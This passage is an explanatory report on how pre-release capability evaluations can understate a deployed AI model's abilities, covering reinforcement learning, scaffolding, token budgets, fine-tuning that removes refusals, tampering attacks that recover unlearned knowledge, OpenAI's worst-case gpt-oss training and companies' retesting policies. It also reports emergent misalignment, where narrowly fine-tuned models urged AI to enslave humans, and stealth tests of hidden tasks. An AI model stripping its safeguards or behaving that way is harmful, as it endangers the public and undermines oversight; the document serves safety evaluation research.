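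If the critics are right, no number of attempts on the base model can establish an upper limit on what the trained model can do, and testers must wait for a checkpoint that has completed most of its reinforcement learning. Testing such a checkpoint is good practice even if the critics are wrong. Sampling a base model many times is more useful as an early warning. A base model that succeeds at a dangerous task a few times in 256 attempts will probably succeed much more often after training, and finding this out early gives the developer time to prepare.

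### Why long tasks strain the method

Most of this evidence comes from problems with a single answer, and Yue and colleagues suggested that agent training over many steps might be different. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* by varying both the number of attempts, *k*, and the number of rounds of tool use allowed in each attempt, *T*. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first search for the director's name and then search for that person. More attempts will not help if the agent can search only once in each attempt.

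Zhai and colleagues trained an agent to answer questions using a search tool. On mathematics without the tool, the agent solved 84 of 100 problems within 64 attempts both before and after training. On questions that needed one search to follow from another, the number it solved rose from 77 to 81, with five gained and one lost. They call this a substantial expansion, but only six questions changed, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. A model with a 1% success rate on a question also has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so the agent may already have been able to solve some of the five "new" questions before training. The starting model had already received instruction training, so the result is weak evidence about a true base model.

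A simple calculation makes a stronger case than these results. Suppose a task takes 200 independent steps and one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time. This training is only sharpening, because the model could already do every step, but no tester could run enough attempts on the earlier model to foresee the improvement. On tasks this long, whether reinforcement learning adds new ability makes little difference to whether a tester can bound what the trained model can do.

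Real agents can often recover from mistakes, and this ability is a large part of what reinforcement learning improves, according to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared small models before and after training on tasks with many rounds of interaction. In matched situations, the trained model chose the better next step in 47% of states in a coding task and 43% in a simple navigation game. After a deliberately inserted mistake, it chose the better step about two-thirds of the time. After such a mistake in the coding task, it completed the task in 38.5% of cases, against 22.9% for the original model.

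The trained models also stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, unlike those Yue and colleagues had tested. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues measured how likely each model was to produce the trained model's actions. Individual actions were fairly ordinary for the original model, but small differences in probability multiplied over a whole successful run, making the trained model around 10⁹⁹ times as likely to produce that exact sequence of text. This number exaggerates the difference in ability, because the original model might complete the task with different words or by another route. But it shows that a run made of plausible steps can be practically impossible to sample.

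Testers also face practical limits. Running hundreds of attempts at a long task is expensive, and someone has to identify which attempts succeeded. A program can check a mathematical answer, but few long, dangerous tasks have an automatic grader that testers can trust.

Shorter runs can hide the effect of training. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few rounds of interaction, the trained model's advantage shrank, and on some tasks the original model did better. A tester who shortened runs to save money could see no difference between checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and wrongly conclude that the training had added nothing.

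## What users and attackers add after release

After a model is released, users write new scaffolding, pay for longer runs and, where they can, train the model further. Premise 4 of the inability argument is that none of this adds much to the dangerous ability. Whether that is true depends a good deal on the ability and on whether outsiders have the weights.

### Scaffolding and tools

Davidson and colleagues sorted post-training enhancements into five kinds: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating training data. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can try most of these, even without access to its weights.

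The gains vary widely. New scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one type of software flaw more than tenfold, while METR's extra tools and answer selection added little to GPT-4's score on general agent tasks. A likely reason is that the original set-up in the software-flaw test lacked something the task needed, while METR's original set-up did not. If so, how much users can add depends partly on how good the tester's scaffolding was.

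Outside scaffolding is sometimes worse than the tester's. METR also ran two open-source agents of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than its own basic agent using the same model. This mildly supports premise 4, but an upper bound has to cover the best scaffolding anyone builds, and METR struggled to find strong agents to compare with its own. Some published agents were built to submit several answers and get feedback on each, which METR's tasks did not allow.

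An attacker practising on a copy of the target's software can have as many tries and as much feedback as they like. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that letting models submit repeatedly improved their scores on all five benchmarks in its main set. Telling the models whether an answer was right helped most when they could then keep searching. A test that allows only one submission can therefore underestimate what a model could do for such an attacker.

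### More computing time per task

Testers usually limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) an agent can read and write on each task. In 2024, METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, which it intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Its agents' success rates had levelled off by that point, which suggests that a user who paid for longer runs would have gained almost nothing.

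Starting with those released around November 2025, models gained more from extra tokens on hacking tasks than older models did. UK AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their private tests with much higher token limits, 50 million in UK AISI's case. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount.

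At the 50-million limit, UK AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive one. An attacker with $1 million could buy about 100,000 runs at the average price.

AISI's July 2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, measured the gain by time horizon. Here, that means the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' estimated horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. In one simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens.

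A tester who capped that attack at 2.5 million tokens would have seen no successes, however many times they repeated it. The rule of three would then give a very low upper limit on the success rate, but only for attackers who also stopped at 2.5 million tokens. UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person would take, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for risk.

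Higher spending is only one reason longer runs now help. UK AISI also gave its agents a tool that compressed their earlier work to fit in the context window, and could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from this scaffolding and how much from the models. But newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffolding, so the plateau METR reported may well have been real for GPT-4.

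Extra computing time does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the scores of every model UK AISI tried levelled off within the usual limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* also found large gains beyond typical published limits in mathematics and hacking, but much smaller ones in health and software engineering. The size of the software gain depends on the starting point, since UK AISI measured a gain of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. UK AISI's explanation is that extra time helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. That would make premise 4 safer to rely on for written advice about biology than for hacking.

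A tester can look for the point where the curve goes flat and treat that as the limit of what more computing time can add. UK AISI recommends this and regards any score from a still-rising curve as a lower bound. On its simulated networks, AISI used up to 100 million tokens and thought success rates would probably keep rising with more.

People have also been too quick to expect agents' scores to level off. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls that when agents first kept improving with more time on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, everyone involved thought the gains would soon level off. More data showed that they did not. On another test, agents had ten hours to train a small model, but some stopped after two to four hours on average. Scaffolding that kept them working might have raised their scores.

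### What fine-tuning changes

Customers can fine-tune some closed models through the developer's own service. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* listed OpenAI as offering this for its GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, and Anthropic only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model. Neither company's service covered its strongest model. A developer can't restrict fine-tuning this way for an *open-weight* model, because anyone can download its weights.

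Fine-tuning can add ability to a model, remove its safeguards, or change its behaviour in ways nobody intended. Only added ability directly contradicts premise 4, but all three can raise the risk from the released model.

Removing safeguards is the best documented change that users and attackers make after release. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a handful of examples was enough to undo its refusals. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that OpenAI had argued that models like GPT-3.5 were not high-risk as long as their providers took reasonable precautions, even as it and other companies were selling or planning fine-tuning services that could undo those precautions.

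Developers can screen customers' training jobs, with mixed results so far. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI auditor that examined the training data and compared the model before and after training. It caught 56.2% of malicious jobs, including some that ordinary content filters could not detect, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, then out of 100,000 jobs the auditor would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag 999 others, so only about one alarm in 19 would be real. The auditor could still be useful as a first filter, but it would not guarantee that nobody has removed the safeguards.

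### The safety gap grows with model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much difference safeguards make in open-weight models. They took Meta's Llama-3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, and tested each one before and after removing its safeguards with published methods. Since nobody can safely publish a test made of real weapons questions and their answers, they multiplied two substitutes together:

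effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of harmless multiple-choice questions on related science that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it tries to answer. The *safety gap* is how much the product of accuracy and compliance increases when the safeguards are removed.

In biology, the accuracy of the Llama models rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But removing them raised compliance from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in every model, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest, because the largest is more accurate. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap did widen with size in both families.

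Most of the original Llama models scored below 0.05, so a developer who tested only these versions would see almost no difference between a small model and one with hundreds of times as many weights. The developer would also learn very little about what an attacker could do with either.

The measure is crude. A model that knew nothing but agreed to every request could score about 0.25 by guessing on the multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning also lowered the models' scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, a loss that multiple-choice accuracy did not reflect. The loss was smaller in larger models, and another method of removing safeguards avoided it. Dombrowski and colleagues also note that they tested only two model families, with fairly basic safeguards.

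These results are less of a problem for premise 4 than they look, because removing the safeguards added almost no knowledge. A tester who had used a good helpful-only version would already have measured what the model knew. But the results are a serious objection to any bound based on testing a model that still refuses harmful requests.

### Changes that nobody intended

A customer who does not intend misuse can also weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Qi and colleagues found this in 2023, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) confirms that it can happen even when the training data contain nothing harmful. The 2025 paper also reports that safety scores shifted with trivial changes to the set-up, which makes it hard to tell how much a particular round of fine-tuning has reduced safety.

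Narrow training can change much more than whether a model refuses requests. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect they called "emergent misalignment". *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describes a fine-tuned model that said AI should enslave humans and gave violent advice in response to harmless questions.

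In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is broad but uneven, with some questions bringing out far worse answers than others. They tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well and stay better behaved, but found no strong example. However, a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, gave some indication of how badly it would answer that question afterwards. This might eventually help developers find weak points before release.

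Emergent misalignment is a change in how a model tends to behave, so it does not refute a claim that the model lacks an ability. It matters when the developer's case for safety also relies on the model behaving well. If a developer finds that a model can write malicious software but almost never does so unprompted, the developer cannot assume that every customer's fine-tuned copy will behave the same way.

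### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers can respond by modifying the model as attackers would, before they release it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a proper assessment of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI made such modifications to the larger of the two models, which they call gpt-oss.

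OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. In that role, they used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods to train gpt-oss not to refuse, and then to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They trained the biology version on specialist data with access to a web browser, and the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

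They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, which for biology means giving a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological threat. If the worst version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below that level too.

In biology, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Much of the improvement over the original gpt-oss came from the browser and the lack of refusals. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that skill.

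The training made little difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability. Scores on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss could complete any of the simulated networks without hints, and neither could o3. The failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which training on hacking did not fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably be noticed on a live system.

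OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the High level, and the company released the model. This is much better support for premise 4 than anyone had for GPT-4. The testers had expert staff, full access to the weights, and methods that few attackers could match in August 2025.

The resulting bound still depends on assumptions. The team had relatively little training data and used simple scaffolding. It tested a near-final checkpoint, which it described as having similar capabilities to the released model, so the exercise also relied on premise 3 to a small extent. OpenAI had also filtered the pretraining data to reduce hazardous biological knowledge, and an attacker might restore some of that knowledge. The team thought this would bring no quick gain, because o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction in biology data, did no better on biology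 tests.

Wallace and colleagues compared a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible with other open-weight models that they had not fine-tuned. This probably made gpt-oss look worse than it was. Fine-tuning the other models the same way would probably have strengthened their claim that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already get.

### Whether tampering tests cover later attacks

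OpenAI's test covered the attacks that its staff thought of. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether testers who use a more powerful kind of attack than they expect to face can also cover attacks they have not thought of. Engineers do something similar when they design a building to carry several times its intended load. For a closed model, the expected attacks are prompts, and the more powerful kind is *tampering*, which changes the model's weights or internal activity.

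Che and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct "unlearn" hazardous biology, which produced 65 versions of the model. They tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six forms of tampering. In the version with the best balance of forgetting and general usefulness, unlearning had cut accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, so a tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but tampering raised it to 66%.

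The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. For a stricter check, the researchers affiliated with UK AISI ran an attack that they kept secret from their co-authors. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 versions. In about 8% of cases, the fine-tuning result therefore underestimated what a new prompt attack would recover. That is good for a practical test but slightly above the 5% that a 95% limit allows. The true reliability is hard to judge because the 65 versions were mostly successive checkpoints from the same eight training runs.

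The original Llama model, which had not unlearned anything, is an exception. The best prompt attack raised its accuracy from 70% to 75%, while the best tampering attack raised it only to 71%. The difference is small and could be chance, but it suggests that tampering is much better at recovering knowledge that training has hidden than at improving on what a model already shows. Premise 4 requires a limit on both the recovery of hidden knowledge and the improvement of existing performance.

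All of these versions came from one small model, and the test was multiple-choice. Che and colleagues also compared tampering attacks to prompt attacks, which makes their result most useful for closed models. It is no evidence that next year's fine-tuning attacks will be no stronger than today's. *TamperBench* (2026) collects many tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit, and measures both how harmful and how useful a model is afterwards. This makes tests easier to compare, but the toolkit can only include attacks that somebody has already invented.

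### How many developers test this way

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler surveyed developers' public reports to find out who had tested versions trained to be as good as possible at a particular dangerous task. Only OpenAI had committed to doing so, and Adler could not tell from its reports whether it was keeping that commitment. One commenter, who had helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled warning then that the tests would be "worse than useless" if they never came to include fine-tuning. The commenter recalled that colleagues agreed and said they would get to it eventually.

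OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is a clear example of what Adler asked for, but gpt-oss was an open-weight model weaker than OpenAI's best closed ones. Testers now often remove refusals, as Anthropic did for most of its human-run biology tests of Mythos 5.1, but that is a smaller step than OpenAI's. UK AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for the tests in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and both models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. Testers don't need a fine-tuned version to interpret a success like that, but they do when a model fails, because fine-tuning might have let it succeed.

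Another commenter objected that when a developer releases a model, its most capable version does not exist yet, because people will keep building better scaffolding. The reply conceded this but noted that companies sometimes have specialised versions of their own and do not seem to test those either.

### When a red team can stand in for attackers

Under Redwood Research's standard, a red team (testers who play attackers) only has to be at least as capable as the attackers it represents. The developer clearly has the advantage over lone terrorists using a closed model, because it can give its testers a version without refusals and let them train it, while the terrorists have only the public product.

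New research does not necessarily invalidate this comparison. When somebody publishes a better way to build scaffolding, the red team can read about it as soon as the terrorists can. A developer that keeps the weights secure can then repeat the test and restrict the model if the result has changed, so each result has to remain valid only until the next test.

Once the weights are public, a single test has to cover everything that anyone will do with them later. The red team's advantages also shrink over time. Wallace and colleagues used training methods that outsiders did not have in 2025, but other developers may since have found or published similar ones. Training runs that only a rich attacker could afford at release may also be cheap a few years later. METR suggests leaving a safety margin for later improvements, but it is hard to choose its size. Eli and Joel, who tried to forecast such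 gains, say their write-up contains a lot of guesswork.

Attackers do not have to be skilled, because they can use what other people have built. A red team could not build all of it in the months before a release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a model for ordinary science or security work could give it dangerous abilities as a by-product. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a well-meaning user who fine-tunes a model, weakens its safeguards without realising it, and publishes the result for anyone to download.

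Comparing a new model with those already available avoids some of this problem, since better methods will usually improve the older models too. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level. Open-weight models have become much more capable since gpt-oss. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matched the hacking performance of a model Anthropic released that June. A developer who now shows that its model adds little to what attackers can already download is comparing it with a model this capable.

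## Safety margins, comparisons and repeat tests

A developer with a reassuring early result needs only a limit on how much stronger the released model will be, or a way to notice the gain before it becomes dangerous. It can leave a margin below the danger level, forecast what the final version will be able to do, compare that version with a model already in use, or keep testing.

### Leaving a margin

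METR has published an example protocol that turns test results into a single number, so the size of a safety margin can be stated. It covers AI agents that could carry out a harmful project from start to finish, whether or not a person started them. METR designed it for a small team to run in about a month on a budget of a few million dollars.

The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and each level takes four times as long as the one below it, up to 64 to 256 hours at level 6. The tester then calculates a score in three steps:

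1. Average the agent's success rates on the tasks within each level.
2. Add up the seven averages to get an overall level, *L*.
3. Convert *L* to a time horizon in hours: *H* = 4^*L* / 60.

One of METR's hypothetical agents completes all the level 0 tasks, 94% of those at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 10% at level 4 and none above that. Its *L* is 3.34, so its horizon is 4^3.34 / 60, or about 1.7 hours.

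Suppose an agent becomes dangerous at a horizon of eight hours. METR does not give such a figure, and it would have to come from a study of how the harm could happen. A developer who expects later training and tools to multiply the horizon by at most four would set its limit at two hours. The agent passes, because its horizon would have to grow by a factor of 4.7 to reach eight hours.

A fourfold margin seems too small for a base model, and only just enough for a model that has already had most of its post-training. The horizon grows by a factor of 4.7 if the agent's success rate rises by an average of 16 percentage points across the seven levels, and METR's study of GPT-4 could not rule out a gain of that size from outside scaffolding alone. OpenAI's own post-training had added about 25 points, which by the same conversion would multiply the horizon by 11. The conversion is rough because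 the GPT-4 study used a different mix of tasks.

The right safety margin also depends on what the developer plans to do next. METR says a developer who wants to train a larger model has to allow for what that model could do if somebody stole it. A developer who wants to publish the weights has to allow for other people's fine-tuning.

METR proposed one limit of its own, a time horizon of one hour. If an agent was below that limit, METR thought that keeping, using or deploying the model, or scaling it up as much as fourfold, was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. It called the limit very conservative and said it could not yet defend a full set of thresholds. Leading models have since far exceeded one hour on METR's later, somewhat different measure.

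More runs make the score more precise but do not help much with choosing the threshold. METR asks for a 95% confidence interval that lies entirely below the threshold. It sees little benefit in going to 99%, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the threshold is in the right place.

A single number can also hide a problem with the test. Another of METR's imaginary agents has a horizon of 2.8 hours, but it fails 30% of the tasks that take several minutes and completes 20% of the month-long ones. METR would treat that score as misleading, because an agent that can sometimes do a month's work is probably failing the short tasks for some fixable reason, and its true ability could be much higher.

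To choose a margin, the developer has to estimate how much ability the testers missed. The basic difficulty, according to Google DeepMind, is that there is no clear point at which a tester has done enough elicitation. UK AISI says its own methods have "a long way to go" before they come close to what a well-motivated actor could get out of a model.

METR suggests giving a team at the developer a month to improve the model's performance. If the team cannot find large improvements, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will without a large effort. The team might still have missed a simple trick, and progress elsewhere could make a large improvement easy a year later. The possibility of a missed trick is a reason for a wider safety margin, but no margin chosen today can be relied on to cover later progress indefinitely.

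The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy (2023), which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks, based its safety margin on training cost. A model counted as dangerous if it already had certain abilities or could gain them through post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that limit is $1 million. OpenAI later assumed a budget of at least $1 million for a hypothetical attacker in its work on gpt-oss.

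This kind of margin is easier to justify than one set in percentage points, because it describes a particular attacker. But it covers only the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time. It is also far too small to cover the developer's own later training, now that some developers use more compute after pretraining than during it.

### Forecasting the final version

A developer that could predict the final version's abilities would not need such a wide safety margin. The usual prediction method is to train a series of smaller models in the same way, plot their scores against the compute used, and extend the curve.

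According to its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most one thousandth of the compute. But on a task called hindsight neglect, GPT-4 reversed a trend in which larger models had done worse. These forecasts were about the effects of more pretraining, so they are little help in predicting the effects of a developer's later reinforcement learning.

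Performance on dangerous tasks is harder to forecast, because a model can improve steadily at parts of a task long before it can complete the whole task. Anthropic reports results on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The test awards up to 16 flags for progress toward an attack and separately counts complete attacks, which let the attacker run any code.

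| Model | Average flags per attempt | Complete attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |

A straight line through the results for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 would predict about nine complete attacks for a model with Opus 5's average. Opus 5 produced 99, although Anthropic had not deliberately trained it on cybersecurity. An upward curve would have given a better forecast, but the earlier results, no attacks from Sonnet 5 and two from Opus 4.8, are not enough to show how sharply it would bend.

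The flags are still useful as a warning. A developer who saw the average rise from 5.56 to 8 between two checkpoints would have good reason to test the next one carefully, even without knowing how many complete attacks to expect.

Forecasts of general ability can also be wrong. Anthropic combines scores from many benchmarks into an index, and it fitted a straight line to the index scores of its best models before Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview and the models in its class scored above the line, so extending it would have underestimated them. Anthropic says the evidence is not conclusive and is watching how later models score.

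A developer can use a forecast as an upper limit only if it knows how often similar forecasts have been too low, and by how much. Few developers publish forecasts of dangerous abilities before training and score them afterwards, so there is little record of these errors.

### Comparing a new model with a released one

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it rated the risk from misaligned behaviour by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model. It judged that Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5 and that its alignment was no more worrying. Anthropic had already assessed this risk as very low for Fable 5, so it gave Opus 5 the same rating.

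Comparisons have an advantage over absolute limits because they can work without the developer knowing how much ability the tests missed. The difference in true ability between two models is the difference in their scores plus the difference in their elicitation gaps. If the testers missed about as much of one model's ability as of the other's, the gaps largely cancel out. But they do not always cancel, as METR found when its basic scaffolding made o1-preview look weaker than older models.

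On Anthropic's index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5, scored 161.3. Anthropic correctly calls them statistically indistinguishable, but the error bars are wide enough that Opus 5 could be about seven points ahead if the errors are independent. That is more than five months of progress at the rate of Anthropic's best models, which gained about 31 points in the two years after Claude Sonnet 3.5. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because the two models share many benchmarks.

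The biology results did not clearly favour either model. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the virology test with images, against 0.56 for Mythos 5. It also matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Anthropic ran these tests on several snapshots and a helpful-only version and reported the highest score on each test, which is good practice when estimating an upper limit. But it ran no expert red-teaming or trials with human participants, because it considered Opus 5 no advance on Mythos 5.

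Much of the evidence that Opus 5 was weaker came from a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its only run. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two runs. In the first, it gave up on distinguishing the two proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the second, it delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. Anthropic says the model kept getting stuck checking its own work.

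Three runs are very little evidence, and this kind of failure is a poor basis for an upper limit. An agent that checks its work so carefully that it runs out of time is almost exactly METR's example of a failure that testers should try to fix before they count it. Better scaffolding, or the training that came after the early snapshot, might prevent this. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run these experiments at scale. Its conclusion may be right, since it also saw this behavior elsewhere, but the human trials it skipped would have been a better check.

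The comparison is more convincing for hacking than for AI research. Opus 5 produced fewer complete attacks than Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, and Anthropic found it substantially behind at exploiting software flaws. On AI research, Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on three of the six tasks Anthropic reported, and Anthropic ran those tests on an earlier snapshot that it considered representative. Opus 5 could therefore be "not more capable overall" and still be more capable at something that matters for a particular risk.

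Two equally capable models can pose different risks if their safeguards differ. Anthropic gave Opus 5 much the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, but let all Opus 5 users look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Anthropic made this change to help customers write safer software, but attackers could also use the model to look for flaws in open-source code. The developer therefore has to weigh the change separately from the capability comparison.

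### When each assessment leans on the one before

Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 5 refers to the one for Fable 5, which updates a risk report on Mythos Preview. If the Mythos Preview report missed something, the omission could carry over to the later assessments.

Small differences can also add up. If each new model were two points stronger than the last on Anthropic's index, every comparison with the previous model would show no significant difference. But after five releases, the newest model would be ten points ahead of the one that had the full assessment, a gap equal to nearly eight months of progress at the average rate. Random errors would partly cancel out over several comparisons, but this drift would not, because developers are trying to make each model better.

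Developers can limit the drift by comparing every new model with the one that had the full assessment, as well as with its immediate predecessor. Anthropic partly did this. On two tests of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without being caught, Opus 5 was stealthier than some recent models but less stealthy than Mythos Preview, the model at the start of the chain. The comparison with Mythos Preview does not depend on the assessment of Fable 5.

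Some developers also compare their models with those of competitors. This can show that a new model adds little to the danger, but the danger may already be high. In 2023, Anthropic rejected this argument, writing that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable to release one of its own. Its current policy allows the argument, but if it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also state how high the overall risk is.

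### Deciding when to test again

A margin or a comparison only has to hold until the next test, so more frequent testing makes a smaller margin acceptable. METR's estimates for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 imply that the horizon of leading models doubled about every five months between March 2023 and February 2026. At that rate, a developer needs to allow for the horizon growing by a factor of about 1.6 between tests if it tests its newest model every three months, or about 2.4 if it tests every six months. These factors are based on average growth, and a single new training method could raise the horizon by that much at once.

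Early company policies scheduled tests by increases in compute and by time. Anthropic's first policy called for a test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It also called for a test at least every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Soon after publishing the policy, Anthropic said that it was testing at regular intervals as compute increased. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company planned to set its warning level low enough to cover the gap between tests.

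Both triggers are necessary. A rule that counted only raw compute would miss the large gains that Davidson and colleagues found from post-training enhancements, which take little additional compute. Effective compute is meant to include such gains, but they can trigger a test only once somebody has measured them. The time limit triggers a test even if nobody has noticed any improvement.

Anthropic has since loosened these rules. The second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time limit to six months. A 2025 version let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds, a phrase that leaves the size of the margin to judgement.

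The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July no longer includes a trigger based on compute in its main rules. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

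The regular reports limit how long a developer can rely on a chain of comparisons before reassessing the overall risk. But Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, so a new report may not include a full new set of tests on each one. The rule for releases between reports is also partly circular, because a developer has to test a model to find out whether it is significantly more capable. A light test may be enough, as long as strong models still score differently on it.

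GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* supports the added transparency but points out that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, it argues that being honest about what a company can do is better than making promises the company will not keep.

OpenAI has also moved away from fixed intervals. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version covers new frontier models and significant changes to existing ones. Opening a model to fine-tuning or publishing its weights can count as such a change, and so can an update that improves the model unexpectedly.

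UK AISI suggests three kinds of event that should lead to a new test:

- the model beats the previous best models on general benchmarks, during training or after release
- the developer changes the system significantly, for example by adding tools or fine-tuning it for a special field
- outsiders make an advance, such as a new agent framework or a new way round safeguards

OpenAI's rule mostly covers events of the first two kinds, which a developer can anticipate. An outside advance can make a model more dangerous without any action by its developer, who may not hear of it for months. This is the best argument for also keeping a time limit.

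### How company policies compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. One criterion covers how a company allows for post-training enhancements. For full marks, a company would have to document its method for including them in tests, or give a safety margin and justify its size with forecasts based on past progress. No company scored above 50%.

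| Company | Thorough elicitation | Regular retesting | Allowing for post-training enhancements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% |
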